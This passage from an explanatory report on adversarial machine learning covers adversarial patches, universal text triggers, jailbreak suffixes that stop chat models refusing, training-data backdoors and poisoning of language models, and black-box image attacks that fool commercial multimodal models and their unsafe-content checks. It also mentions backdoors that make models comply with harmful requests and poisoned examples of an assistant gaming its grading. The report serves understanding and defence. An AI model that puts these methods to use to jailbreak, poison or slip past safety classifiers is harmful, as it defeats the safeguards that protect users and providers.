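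### Patches that work in front of a camera

A perturbation that covers the whole image is awkward to use outside a computer, because the attacker would have to alter everything the camera sees. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. They replaced a small part of the image completely and left the rest alone. The patch p maximises the average of

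log Pr(target class | image x with p pasted at location l after transformation t)

over many images, locations and transformations such as rotation and scaling. The averaging forces the search to find a pattern that works wherever it lands and whatever surrounds it. The subtle perturbations that Kurakin and colleagues printed had no such preparation, and many of them stopped working once a camera had photographed them.

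Brown and colleagues computed a single patch designed to make five ImageNet classifiers output "toaster". They printed it on an ordinary colour printer and laid it on a table next to a banana. VGG16, one of the five classifiers, labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards.

Beyond that one scene, the researchers ran a larger digital test, pasting patches of each size at random places in 400 test images. They plot success rate against patch size, so there is no single figure to compare with the fooling rates above. The patch did far better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size, so the classifier was not simply recognizing a toaster. However, the patch has to be much larger than a change tailored to one image. On a phone app whose model the researchers could not inspect, it worked only when it filled a significant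 part of the picture.

Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits the way ImageNet classifiers learn. Each training photograph has one correct label even when it shows several objects, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent one, and the patch is more prominent to it than any real object. They disguised the patch as a tie-dye peace sign and found that it kept much of its effectiveness. A person who notices such a sticker may take it for art. A patch changes pixels by more than the usual L∞ limit, so robust accuracy measured at 8/255 is a poor measure of resistance to patches.

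### How gradients rank words

For text, the attacker adds a few tokens to the front or end of every input. As the first section explained, nobody can change a token by 1%, so the gradient can't be followed directly. It can still rank the possible replacements. Let e be the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of a candidate replacement, and g the gradient of the average loss with respect to e. The straight-line approximation from FGSM predicts that the swap changes the loss by

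(e′ − e)·g

Suppose embeddings have two numbers instead of hundreds. The current token is at (0.2, 0.1), the gradient is (−1.0, 0.5), and the attacker wants to lower the loss for a chosen output. A candidate at (0.9, 0.0) differs from the current token by (0.7, −0.1), so the predicted change in loss is 0.7 × −1.0 + −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.75. For a candidate at (0.3, 0.8), the predicted change is 0.1 × −1.0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.25, an increase. One gradient is enough to score the entire vocabulary this way, whereas testing each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens directly would take 50,257 runs of the model. The prediction is rough because the jump from one token to another is large, so the attacker runs the model on the few best candidates, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats the process.

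In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used this method to find triggers for several kinds of language model. They also tried a version of PGD that takes a small step in embedding space and then moves to the nearest real token, but it converged more slowly.

Their first target was a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They excluded sentiment words from the search, since putting "awful" in front of a positive review would prove little. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting those three words in front of positive reviews cut accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

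For the next task, a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Putting the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut accuracy on the "implies" pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less on all three models tested, including one that played no part in the search. The trigger works because "nobody" is the word most strongly associated with the "contradicts" label in the training data, and the models had learned the association. Wallace and colleagues confirmed this by skipping the search and using other words with strong associations, which lowered accuracy nearly as much. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that attacks exploit patterns that predict the label in the data. The reverse attack, on contradiction pairs, lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average.

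Wallace and colleagues then attacked a model that answers questions by copying a phrase from a paragraph. They inserted text containing an answer of their choice and counted a success only if the model returned exactly that answer. The triggers succeeded on 31.6% of "why" questions and on 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in the finished "where" trigger raised its success rate from 46.7% to 49.2%. When the researchers cut each question down to its first word, the "who", "when" and "where" triggers worked every time. The model had largely learned to look for something resembling a place or a name near certain words, which the triggers supply.

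They also searched for six tokens that would make GPT-2, which continues whatever text it gets, write racist text. Of 100 samples, 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. The trigger included the name of a racial group, so they tested that word alone, and only 2% of samples were explicitly racist.

Most of these triggers look like gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple checks can catch ungrammatical strings, and aims to generate natural-sounding triggers instead. A filter for film reviews could run such a check, but it would be harder to use on a chatbot, which has to accept code, typing errors and dozens of languages.

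### A suffix that works on many requests

Chat models refuse many harmful requests because their developers train them to. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, looked for a string that would stop a model from refusing when a user adds it to the end of a request. They aimed for a reply that opens by agreeing to the request, since a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. Targeting a complete harmful answer would have tied the attack to one request and one wording.

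They used gradients to shortlist token swaps, as Wallace and colleagues had, and averaged over 25 harmful requests to get one suffix for all of them. On 100 requests that the search hadn't used, the suffix for Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, worked 98% of the time, and the suffix for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat worked 84% of the time. The best earlier method, AutoPrompt, also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama 2. The main difference is that AutoPrompt chooses one position in the string and then looks for a better token there, while the newer search compares swaps across all positions.

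An attack counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, and people judged the doubtful cases. The answer didn't have to be correct or useful to a criminal. Both models are also small and date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

The suffix made for many requests worked better on Llama 2 than suffixes made for one request each, which succeeded 56% of the time. Suffixes made for one request can still work on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than 1,000 suffixes, each made for a single request to Google's Gemma 2. Most worked on over 2% of the other harmful requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%, so an attacker can make many suffixes and keep the best.

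### How tainted examples plant a backdoor

A universal trigger has to exploit whatever the model happened to learn, which is why the results look so odd. An attacker who can tamper with training can choose the trigger freely. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered customers who pay someone else to train a network, or who download a trained one and adapt it. The supplier wants the network to pass the customer's tests and fail on cue. The procedure is short:

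1. Choose a trigger, such as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image.
2. Copy some of the training images, add the trigger to the copies and give them the label the attacker wants.
3. Train the network in the usual way on the original images and the altered copies together.
4. Deliver the network. Anyone who later adds the trigger to an image gets the attacker's label.

The 3-versus-7 classifier shows why accuracy on normal images doesn't drop. In normal digits the corner pixel is always black, so its value is 0 and its weight adds nothing to the score. The weight's gradient is proportional to the pixel's value, so it is also 0 on every normal image. Only the altered copies change the weight, and they all push it in the same direction. If they drive it to −12, a normal 3 that scored 4 still scores 4, but with the corner pixel lit it scores −8, and the model labels it a 7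 with 99.97% confidence.

Gu and colleagues checked that the corner was dark in all the normal digits before building their attack, and their results came close to this ideal. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mislabel one digit as another. The error rate on normal digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the attack, and in some cases was slightly lower. Digits with the lit pixel got the attacker's label at least 99.9% of the time. They also found that some filters in the network's first layer had become dedicated to detecting the trigger.

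The researchers then backdoored networks that find road signs in photographs taken from a car. The triggers were a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. All three backdoored networks classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. However, the network with the bomb trigger got only 76.3% of normal speed-limit signs right, compared with 88.3% for the clean network, so a customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

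Adapting the network to a new task weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US network on clean photographs of Swedish signs. It then classified 74.9% of normal Swedish signs correctly, slightly better than a network adapted from one without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network without the backdoor. The supplier could strengthen the backdoor's effect by amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger before delivery. One setting left 68.3% accuracy on normal signs and 45.1% on signs with the trigger. A customer who could compare it with a backdoor-free network would notice the lower accuracy on normal signs, but customers who download a network usually have nothing to compare it with.

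The supplier could change the labels in all these attacks. NIST describes a more limited attacker, who can add training examples but cannot control their labels. The backdoors this attacker plants, called "clean-label" backdoors, typically need more poisoned examples.

### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Gu and colleagues controlled the whole training process, and they reported that their attack on digit recognition succeeded with 10% of the training images altered. An outsider can't alter 10% of the text that a large AI company uses to train its language models. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to alter a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

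*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers), and gave each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. With three runs per setting, and some extra runs on half or double the usual text, they trained 72 models.

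The study measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant clearly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in every size of model. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An earlier study had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data. For the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

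The digit example suggests one reason extra clean text makes so little difference. If the trigger phrase never appears in clean text, training on that text does little to change what the model has learned about the phrase. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution of the poisoned examples.

The team found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, to give Llama 3.1 8B a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The model still refused without the trigger,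 and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's own service.

An outsider could plausibly get 250 documents into a training set that comes from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. But their study didn't attack a real product. Its largest model is small by current standards, and the team didn't test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the later training that makes a model a safe assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned text had been mixed in. Anthropic's announcement describes the backdoors as simple ones "designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". More complicated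 behaviour may need more documents.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

If extra clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor, one might still expect it to do no harm. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which it creates the backdoor. Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They told one copy of the model always to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users who introduced themselves as Michael. They kept only replies that were pure lists of numbers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German at all. (Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up such traits from apparently unrelated data if it starts from the same weights as the model that wrote it.)

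A fresh copy of Qwen fine-tuned on those 5,000 lists never answered in German. Adding 100,000 similar lists that an ordinary copy had written for users with other names or no name produced a model that answered 72.0% of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists gave at most 4.0% German replies. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, German replies peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all were clean or all were poisoned.

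Three other experiments had the same structure. In the first, the poisoned examples were outdated bird names from an 1838 book, which can lead a model to write like a person from the 19th century. In the second, the examples showed an assistant gaming the grading of its tasks under a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that asked it to. Developers sometimes add such a prompt so that the model connects the bad behaviour with the request and behaves well otherwise. The third experiment used handwritten digits again, with a white patch as the trigger.

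| What the researchers measured when the trigger was present | Trained on poisoned examples only | Trained on a mix with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Replies in a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned replies, such as harmful advice | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Patched digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the digit experiment, the poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with the patch and the label 7. The network classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, with or without clean data. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 made the backdoor spread to digits the attacker had never poisoned. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the kind of clean data matters, not just the amount. The misalignment result is the weakest of the four because the untrained model already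 gave misaligned replies 4.3% of the time and the researchers used the highest rate from each run.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect by what the model can tell apart. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the trait. The task takes up most of the prompt and the name is one word, so training attributes the trait to the task, and nothing shows when someone asks an ordinary question. Clean lists contain the same task without the trait. The name is then the only remaining explanation. They put this into a formula for the share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present:

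L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists attributing the behavior to the task and the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. With unrelated clean data, q is 0 and L stays at 3%. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the formula's shape, so the closeness to 72% doesn't confirm it. The formula also can't explain why Gemma 3, the other model they tested, learned German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

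The result fits with the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found, because their training sets always included plenty of clean text. Their fine-tuning sets also paired each poisoned harmful request with a harmful request that had no trigger and received a refusal. Their models therefore always had the contrast that Clarke's poison-only models lacked. A minimum amount of poison is still necessary, since Qwen needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones.

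These experiments used two small language models, one digit classifier, and data the researchers made for the purpose, but they expose a gap in a common precaution. A company that buys a batch of training data could fine-tune a test model on that batch alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with its own clean data.

### Universal and backdoor triggers compared

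As NIST notes, an attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching the training data, by changing the training code or the finished weights.

| | Universal trigger | Backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | The inputs to the model in use. Finding the trigger usually takes the weights of that model or a similar one. | Some of the training data, the training code or the weights, and later the inputs. |
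| When the flaw enters | During ordinary training, without anyone intending it. | When the attacker tampers with the data, the training or the finished model. |
| Does ordinary testing reveal it? | No, because accuracy on unaltered inputs is normal. A tester with the weights can run the same search as the attacker. | Usually not, because accuracy on unaltered inputs stays close to normal and the tester doesn't know which pattern to try. |
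| What removes it | Training on perturbed images reduces it (from 93.7% to 76.2% fooled in one test) but doesn't remove it. | Training a new model on clean data. Further clean training of the same model can weaken the backdoor without removing it. |

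## How can one input work on models the attacker cannot inspect, and on many deployments at once?

FGSM and PGD need the model's weights, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models private. An attacker who can only send inputs and read outputs can compute the perturbation on a different model and rely on it also working on the target. If the service returns scores, the attacker can instead estimate the gradient from them. Even labels alone are enough to trace the boundary between one label and the next.

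### Training a substitute on the target's labels

The attackers in Biggio's PDF experiment trained a substitute, but they knew what type of classifier they faced. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave up that advantage. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a neural network on them without revealing its design or weights. The network labelled 94.97% of digits correctly. For each image the researchers sent, they got back one label and no score. Their attack had four steps:

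1. Write 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and ask MetaMind to label them.
2. Train a small network, the substitute, on those labels.
3. Shift the pixels of each image by 0.1 in the direction that changes the substitute's answer fastest, and ask MetaMind to label the shifted copies.
4. Add the copies to the training set, retrain the substitute and repeat.

After six rounds, the 100 digits had grown to 6,400 labelled images, but the substitute still classified only 67% of test digits correctly. The attack could still work because it needs a substitute whose decision boundaries are similar to the target's, and a poor classifier can have them. FGSM images computed on the substitute with a budget of 0.3 fooled MetaMind's network 78.72% of the time. When the researchers started from 150 digits from the standard test set, the figure was 84.24%. Both results used a large budget (0.3 is 76 brightness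 levels) and counted any wrong label as a success.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack that used only 800 label queries on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Amazon's classifier then mislabelled 96.19% of the altered inputs, and Google's mislabelled 88.94%. The researchers attacked only models in their own accounts.

The 3-versus-7 classifier from the first section shows why a rough copy is good enough. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can lower the score by 9.8. If the signs of the substitute's weights match the target's on only three pixels out of four, the perturbation pushes the wrong way on the remaining quarter, and the score falls by 9.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 4.9. That still lowers a digit's score from 4 to −0.9, so the model mislabels it. Papernot and colleagues found that their substitutes' gradients correlated with the target's.

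In this attack, the attacker queries the target only while training the substitute. After that, they can make any number of adversarial inputs without contacting the target.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If a service returns the probability of each label, the attacker can measure how a small change to the image affects the probability of the label they want. Estimating one gradient by changing one number at a time would take more than half a million queries on Inception v3, the classifier that Kurakin and colleagues attacked, because its input images are made of 268,203 numbers.

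Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once. They added a faint pattern of random noise to the image, then subtracted the same pattern from it, and compared the two probabilities. A pattern that raises the probability when added must point partly along the gradient. Averaging over n patterns gives the estimate

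g ≈ [1/(2nσ)] · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where P is the probability of the attacker's chosen label, uᵢ is a noise pattern and σ is its strength.

For an image with two pixels, a true gradient of (3, −1) and σ = 0.01, the pattern (1, 1) produces a difference of 0.04 between the two probabilities. Dividing by 2σ gives 2, so this pattern contributes (2, 2). The pattern (1, −1) produces a difference of 0.08 and contributes (4, −4). The average is (3, −1), which is the true gradient. With a few dozen patterns and 268,203 numbers, the estimate is much rougher, but PGD can still use it because it takes many steps and each one only has to be more right than wrong.

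Some services return scores for only the top few labels, which usually don't include the one the attacker wants. The researchers therefore started from a picture that already had that label, such as a real photograph of a dog, and changed it in stages to look more like the original picture, keeping "dog" on the returned list throughout. This method made Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service, return a label of their choice. The service gave at most ten labels per picture, with scores that didn't add up to one, and Google hadn't published the list of possible labels.

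### Searching with labels alone

When a model returns only its top label, the attacker has to construct a score. Ilyas and Engstrom's team added random noise to the image many times and checked how often the model still gave the same label. If 40 of 50 noisy copies are labeled "dog" before a step and 45 of 50 are afterwards, the step has moved the image further into the region that the model calls "dog". This comparison takes 100 queries.

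Other label-only methods, such as HopSkipJumpAttack, follow the boundary between two labels. If the original image shows a cat, the attacker can start from a photograph of a dog. The attacker blends the two equally, and the model's label for the blend shows which half of the path between them contains the boundary. Each further query halves the remaining section, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance. The attacker then sends slightly noisy copies of the image at the boundary. On average, the noise in the copies that the model still labels "dog" points deeper into the dog region. After moving the image in that direction, the attacker blends it towards the cat again and reaches a boundary point that looks more like the cat. These steps repeat until the difference from the original is within the budget.

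Ilyas and Engstrom's team tested their three attacks on Inception v3, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. They gave each image a random target label and used 1,000 images, except in the label-only attack, which used 100. The last two columns below assume a service that charges $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price they quote for one commercial image filter, and accepts one query per second.

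| What the service returns | Success rate | Median queries per image | Cost per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 | 3 hours |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 | 14 hours |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 31 days |

Withholding scores made the attack take more than 200 times as many queries but did not prevent it. An attacker who will accept any wrong label has an easier task. Square Attack, the score-based part of AutoAttack, uses at most 5,000 queries.

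### From open image encoders to commercial models

Chatbots such as GPT, Claude and Gemini accept pictures as well as text. Multimodal models like these usually contain an image encoder, a network that converts a picture into embeddings that the language model takes as input. The companies don't publish their encoders, but OpenAI released an earlier one, CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes attacks that use CLIP as the substitute.

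The attacker picks a source picture, such as a bowl of fruit, and a target picture, such as a street market, then changes the fruit picture in small gradient steps, within the budget, until the open encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as the market picture. The attacker sends the altered picture to the commercial model and asks for a description. To score the result, researchers have another language model rate from 0 to 1 how closely this description matches the commercial model's description of the real market picture.

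Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried the 2023 method on GPT-4o in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, and it succeeded on only 2% of pictures. They noticed that perturbations from failed attacks looked like uniform noise, and that about a fifth of the resulting descriptions used vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract". So they cropped the altered picture at random before each of the 300 steps, keeping at least half of it, and enlarged the crop to full size. Each crop then has to resemble the target on its own, which builds recognisable details into the perturbation. They also averaged over three versions of CLIP so that the perturbation couldn't rely on features specific to one.

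Two later attacks build on this. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched the embeddings in several late layers of the encoders instead of only the last. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) matched small regions of the two pictures as well as the whole, and simulated changes in brightness and colour at each step. The rates below are for a budget of 16 levels, twice what most image papers use.

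| Attack | Open models used | A success is a similarity of | Success on commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Three CLIP encoders | More than 0.3 | GPT-4o 95%, Gemini 2.0 78%, Claude 3.5 29% |
| Nie and colleagues | Three CLIP encoders | More than 0.5 | GPT-5.4 77.2%, Gemini 3.1 80.9%, Claude 4.6 81.6%, Grok 4.3 85.7% |
| Jia and colleagues | Three CLIP encoders and two other open models | At least 0.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol 61.4%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 81.2%, Claude Opus 5 75.6% |

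Nie and colleagues' attacks succeeded an average of 77.1% of the time across ten commercial models. Jia and colleagues averaged 75.0% across six, and 66.7% across five newer ones that they tested in August 2026. In both studies, the attackers sent nothing to the target until the picture was finished. On six of the commercial models that Nie and colleagues tested, the success rate fell from 81.4% with a budget of 16 levels to 67.3% with 12 and 47.7% with 8.

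A similarity of 0.5 is also a loose standard. Li and colleagues labelled each target picture with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o's descriptions of the altered pictures contained at least one keyword 82% of the time, but all of them only 13% of the time. The descriptions typically give the right sort of scene but get details wrong or leave them out. That is enough to do damage in some uses. Nie and colleagues altered violent, sexual and other prohibited pictures and asked the models whether they were unsafe. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the originals as unsafe, but only 9.1% of the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 65.7% of the originals and 1.0% of the altered ones. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5, as the attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with a lot.

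Newer models aren't reliably harder to attack. The 2025 attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 29.1% on GPT-5.4 when Nie and colleagues repeated it, partly because of their stricter threshold. On Claude, the rate rose despite that threshold, from 29% on version 3.5 to 42.8% on version 4.6. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, 4.7. However, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that the small GPT-5 models resisted transferred attacks better than the small GPT-4.1 models when asked whether a picture matched a caption.

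These attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture, but universal versions use one perturbation for many pictures. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports a 61.7% success rate on GPT-4o when one perturbation per target was added to pictures that hadn't been used to compute it.

### Why image jailbreaks mostly failed to transfer

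A year before these results, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) came to almost the opposite conclusion in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They tested more than 40 open models, looking for a picture that would make a model comply with harmful requests of any kind. The search always worked on the model it targeted, but the resulting pictures did nothing to other models, even ones with the same image encoder or language model. A picture optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight and none outside the group.

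Schaeffer and colleagues found that image attacks transferred only between near-identical models. When two models started from the same weights and differed only in that one had trained on more data, an image made for one raised the other's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. Attacking eight close relatives of a target worked nearly as well as attacking the target directly. They stress that they don't claim transferable image attacks are impossible.

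Li, Nie and Jia only needed the target model to recognise something that isn't in the picture. Nie and colleagues' perturbations contain faint outlines of the target scene, such as a street market, and any encoder that has learned to recognise that scene is likely to pick them up. Schaeffer's pictures instead had to change how the language model behaves. Nothing in an ordinary picture means "comply with this request", so the search had to exploit details of how one particular model feeds picture embeddings into its language model.

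*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes mathematically how a change to the input can transfer between models when a change to their internal values does not. Suppose two networks give identical answers to every input. Each computes two internal numbers and reports one of them as its score, but the first network stores the score first and the second stores it second. Any change to the input affects both networks' scores equally. If an attacker instead subtracts 2 from the first stored number in each network, the first network's score falls by 2 and the second's doesn't change.

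They extended this to networks with H internal numbers whose arrangements differ by a random rotation. An internal change designed for one network has on average √(2/(πH)) times as much effect on the other, and that effect is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help. For H = 4,096, the effect is about 1.2% as large. Gupta and colleagues argue that pictures behave like internal changes in these open models, because the part connecting the image encoder to the language model differs from one model to the next. Text goes in through a vocabulary that the models largely share. When they optimised text suffixes on two of the same open models, the suffixes worked up to 100% of the time on some other models but not at all on others.

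The later attacks on commercial models show that this can't be true of pictures in general. The rotation argument explains the failure of Schaeffer's jailbreaks well, but it is a simplification, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test models that process pictures and text together from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues also suggested that, because a 512 × 512 colour picture can take about 10^1,900,000 different values, a search has countless ways to break one model and nothing steers it towards one that breaks others. Random cropping rules out many of those solutions, which may be part of why it improved transfer so much.

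### What "at scale" adds

CORTEX's highest technical bands refer to perturbations "at scale". In a risk score, scale concerns deployment: how many people use the same model, how many products share its parts, and how little effort an attacker needs to try again. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, a 2016 paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, uses the phrase to mean adversarial training on a large dataset, ImageNet.

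Suppose a company finds that 1% of adversarial inputs get past its model. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. It reaches 95% after 299 attempts. If p is 0.1%, the chance is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. Attempts also take little compute. Nie and colleagues needed about 245 seconds per picture on one gaming graphics card, which is roughly 350 pictures a day.

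Attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. It overstates the risk if only a few requests can ever succeed. Suppose 2% of requests get through half the time and the other 98% never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts at one request has only a 2% chance of success. The formula understates the risk if the attacker learns from failures. If the success rate starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 99.8%. The score-based attack on Inception v3 is an extreme case, because nearly all of its 11,550 queries "fail" but each one makes the next more informative.

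Suppose 10,000 people use copies of one model, and an image has a 1% chance of fooling it. Because the copies share weights, the image will fool either nearly all of them or nearly none. If they failed independently, it would fool about 100. The average is the same in both cases, but an attacker can open an account, try a few hundred images, and send out only one that works. In practice, products based on the same model have different instructions, resize pictures differently and add some randomness to their answers, so that image won't work everywhere.

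### Do models that share parts fail together?

Products often share a base model or an encoder without sharing all their weights. Perplexity's Sonar, for example, began as Llama 3.3. Gupta and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between such related models by fine-tuning a small Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saving 13 versions along the way. An attack optimised on one version consistently transferred to others, often with no loss of strength. This was an internal attack on the embeddings, the type that failed to transfer between independently built models, so the shared starting point made the difference. The fine-tuning was brief, at most 800 steps, and longer training would probably make the versions less alike. In Schaeffer's experiments, a picture made for a model after one round of training had lost most of its effect by the third.

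Sharing one component is weaker evidence that two models will fail on the same input. Schaeffer's jailbreaks did not transfer better between models with the same image encoder. A shared encoder may matter more for images with disguised content. Li and colleagues' attack succeeded at almost the same rate on GPT-4o (95%) and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (94%), and on Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning (35%) and without it (37%). They suggest that each pair shares similar vision components and that the reasoning happens only in text.

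Models from different companies can also fail on the same picture, which matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. Nie and colleagues fooled GPT-5.4 with 77.2% of their pictures and Claude 4.6 with 81.6%. If both rates come from the same pictures, at least 58.8% of them fooled both models, since the two rates add up to 158.8%. The overlap would be 63% if the failures were independent, and it could be at most 77.2%. An attack succeeds when the model's description of the picture resembles the attacker's target, so two fooled models would usually agree about a scene that isn't there.

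### Rate limits and query monitoring

Query limits work best against attacks that depend on feedback from the target. At one query per second, the label-only attack takes a month per image and sends the service millions of nearly identical pictures, an easy pattern to look for. An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, but this takes more effort and money. Papernot and colleagues were already reducing their queries in 2016 to stay under quotas and avoid detection. They doubled the number of images for a few rounds, then added a fixed number each round. Starting from 100 images, three doublings followed by three rounds of 400 new images take 2,000 queries, compared with 6,400 for six doublings.

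Neither measure offers much protection against an image computed entirely on open encoders, because the service receives only the finished input. The provider could still notice someone testing a few hundred candidates to find the best one, but that is a small number for a busy account.

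## Are large language and multimodal models less vulnerable than small classifiers?

FGSM and PGD do not depend on a model being small, and the altered pictures in the previous section fooled GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 most of the time. In experiments that vary only size, larger models resist attacks better on some tasks and no better on others. Training against attacks and longer reasoning have helped more than size, mainly against hostile text.

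### Pictures and sound can change by small amounts

An attacker can change a picture gradually, whereas changing text means swapping whole tokens. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about pictures, takes in 336 × 336 pixels in three colours, or 338,688 numbers. Its image encoder cuts the picture into 576 squares and turns each one into an embedding. A small connecting network converts these embeddings to the size the language model uses, and the language model receives them alongside the embeddings of the typed question. The image embeddings don't have to match any word in the vocabulary, so a small change to a pixel produces a slightly different input that is still valid.

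Backpropagation can follow this whole path in reverse, from the model's answer to the pixels. Suppose the attacker wants the model to describe a photograph of a cat as "a dog on a beach". If t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of that answer, the loss is

L = −Σₖ log P(tₖ | picture, question, t₁ … tₖ₋₁)

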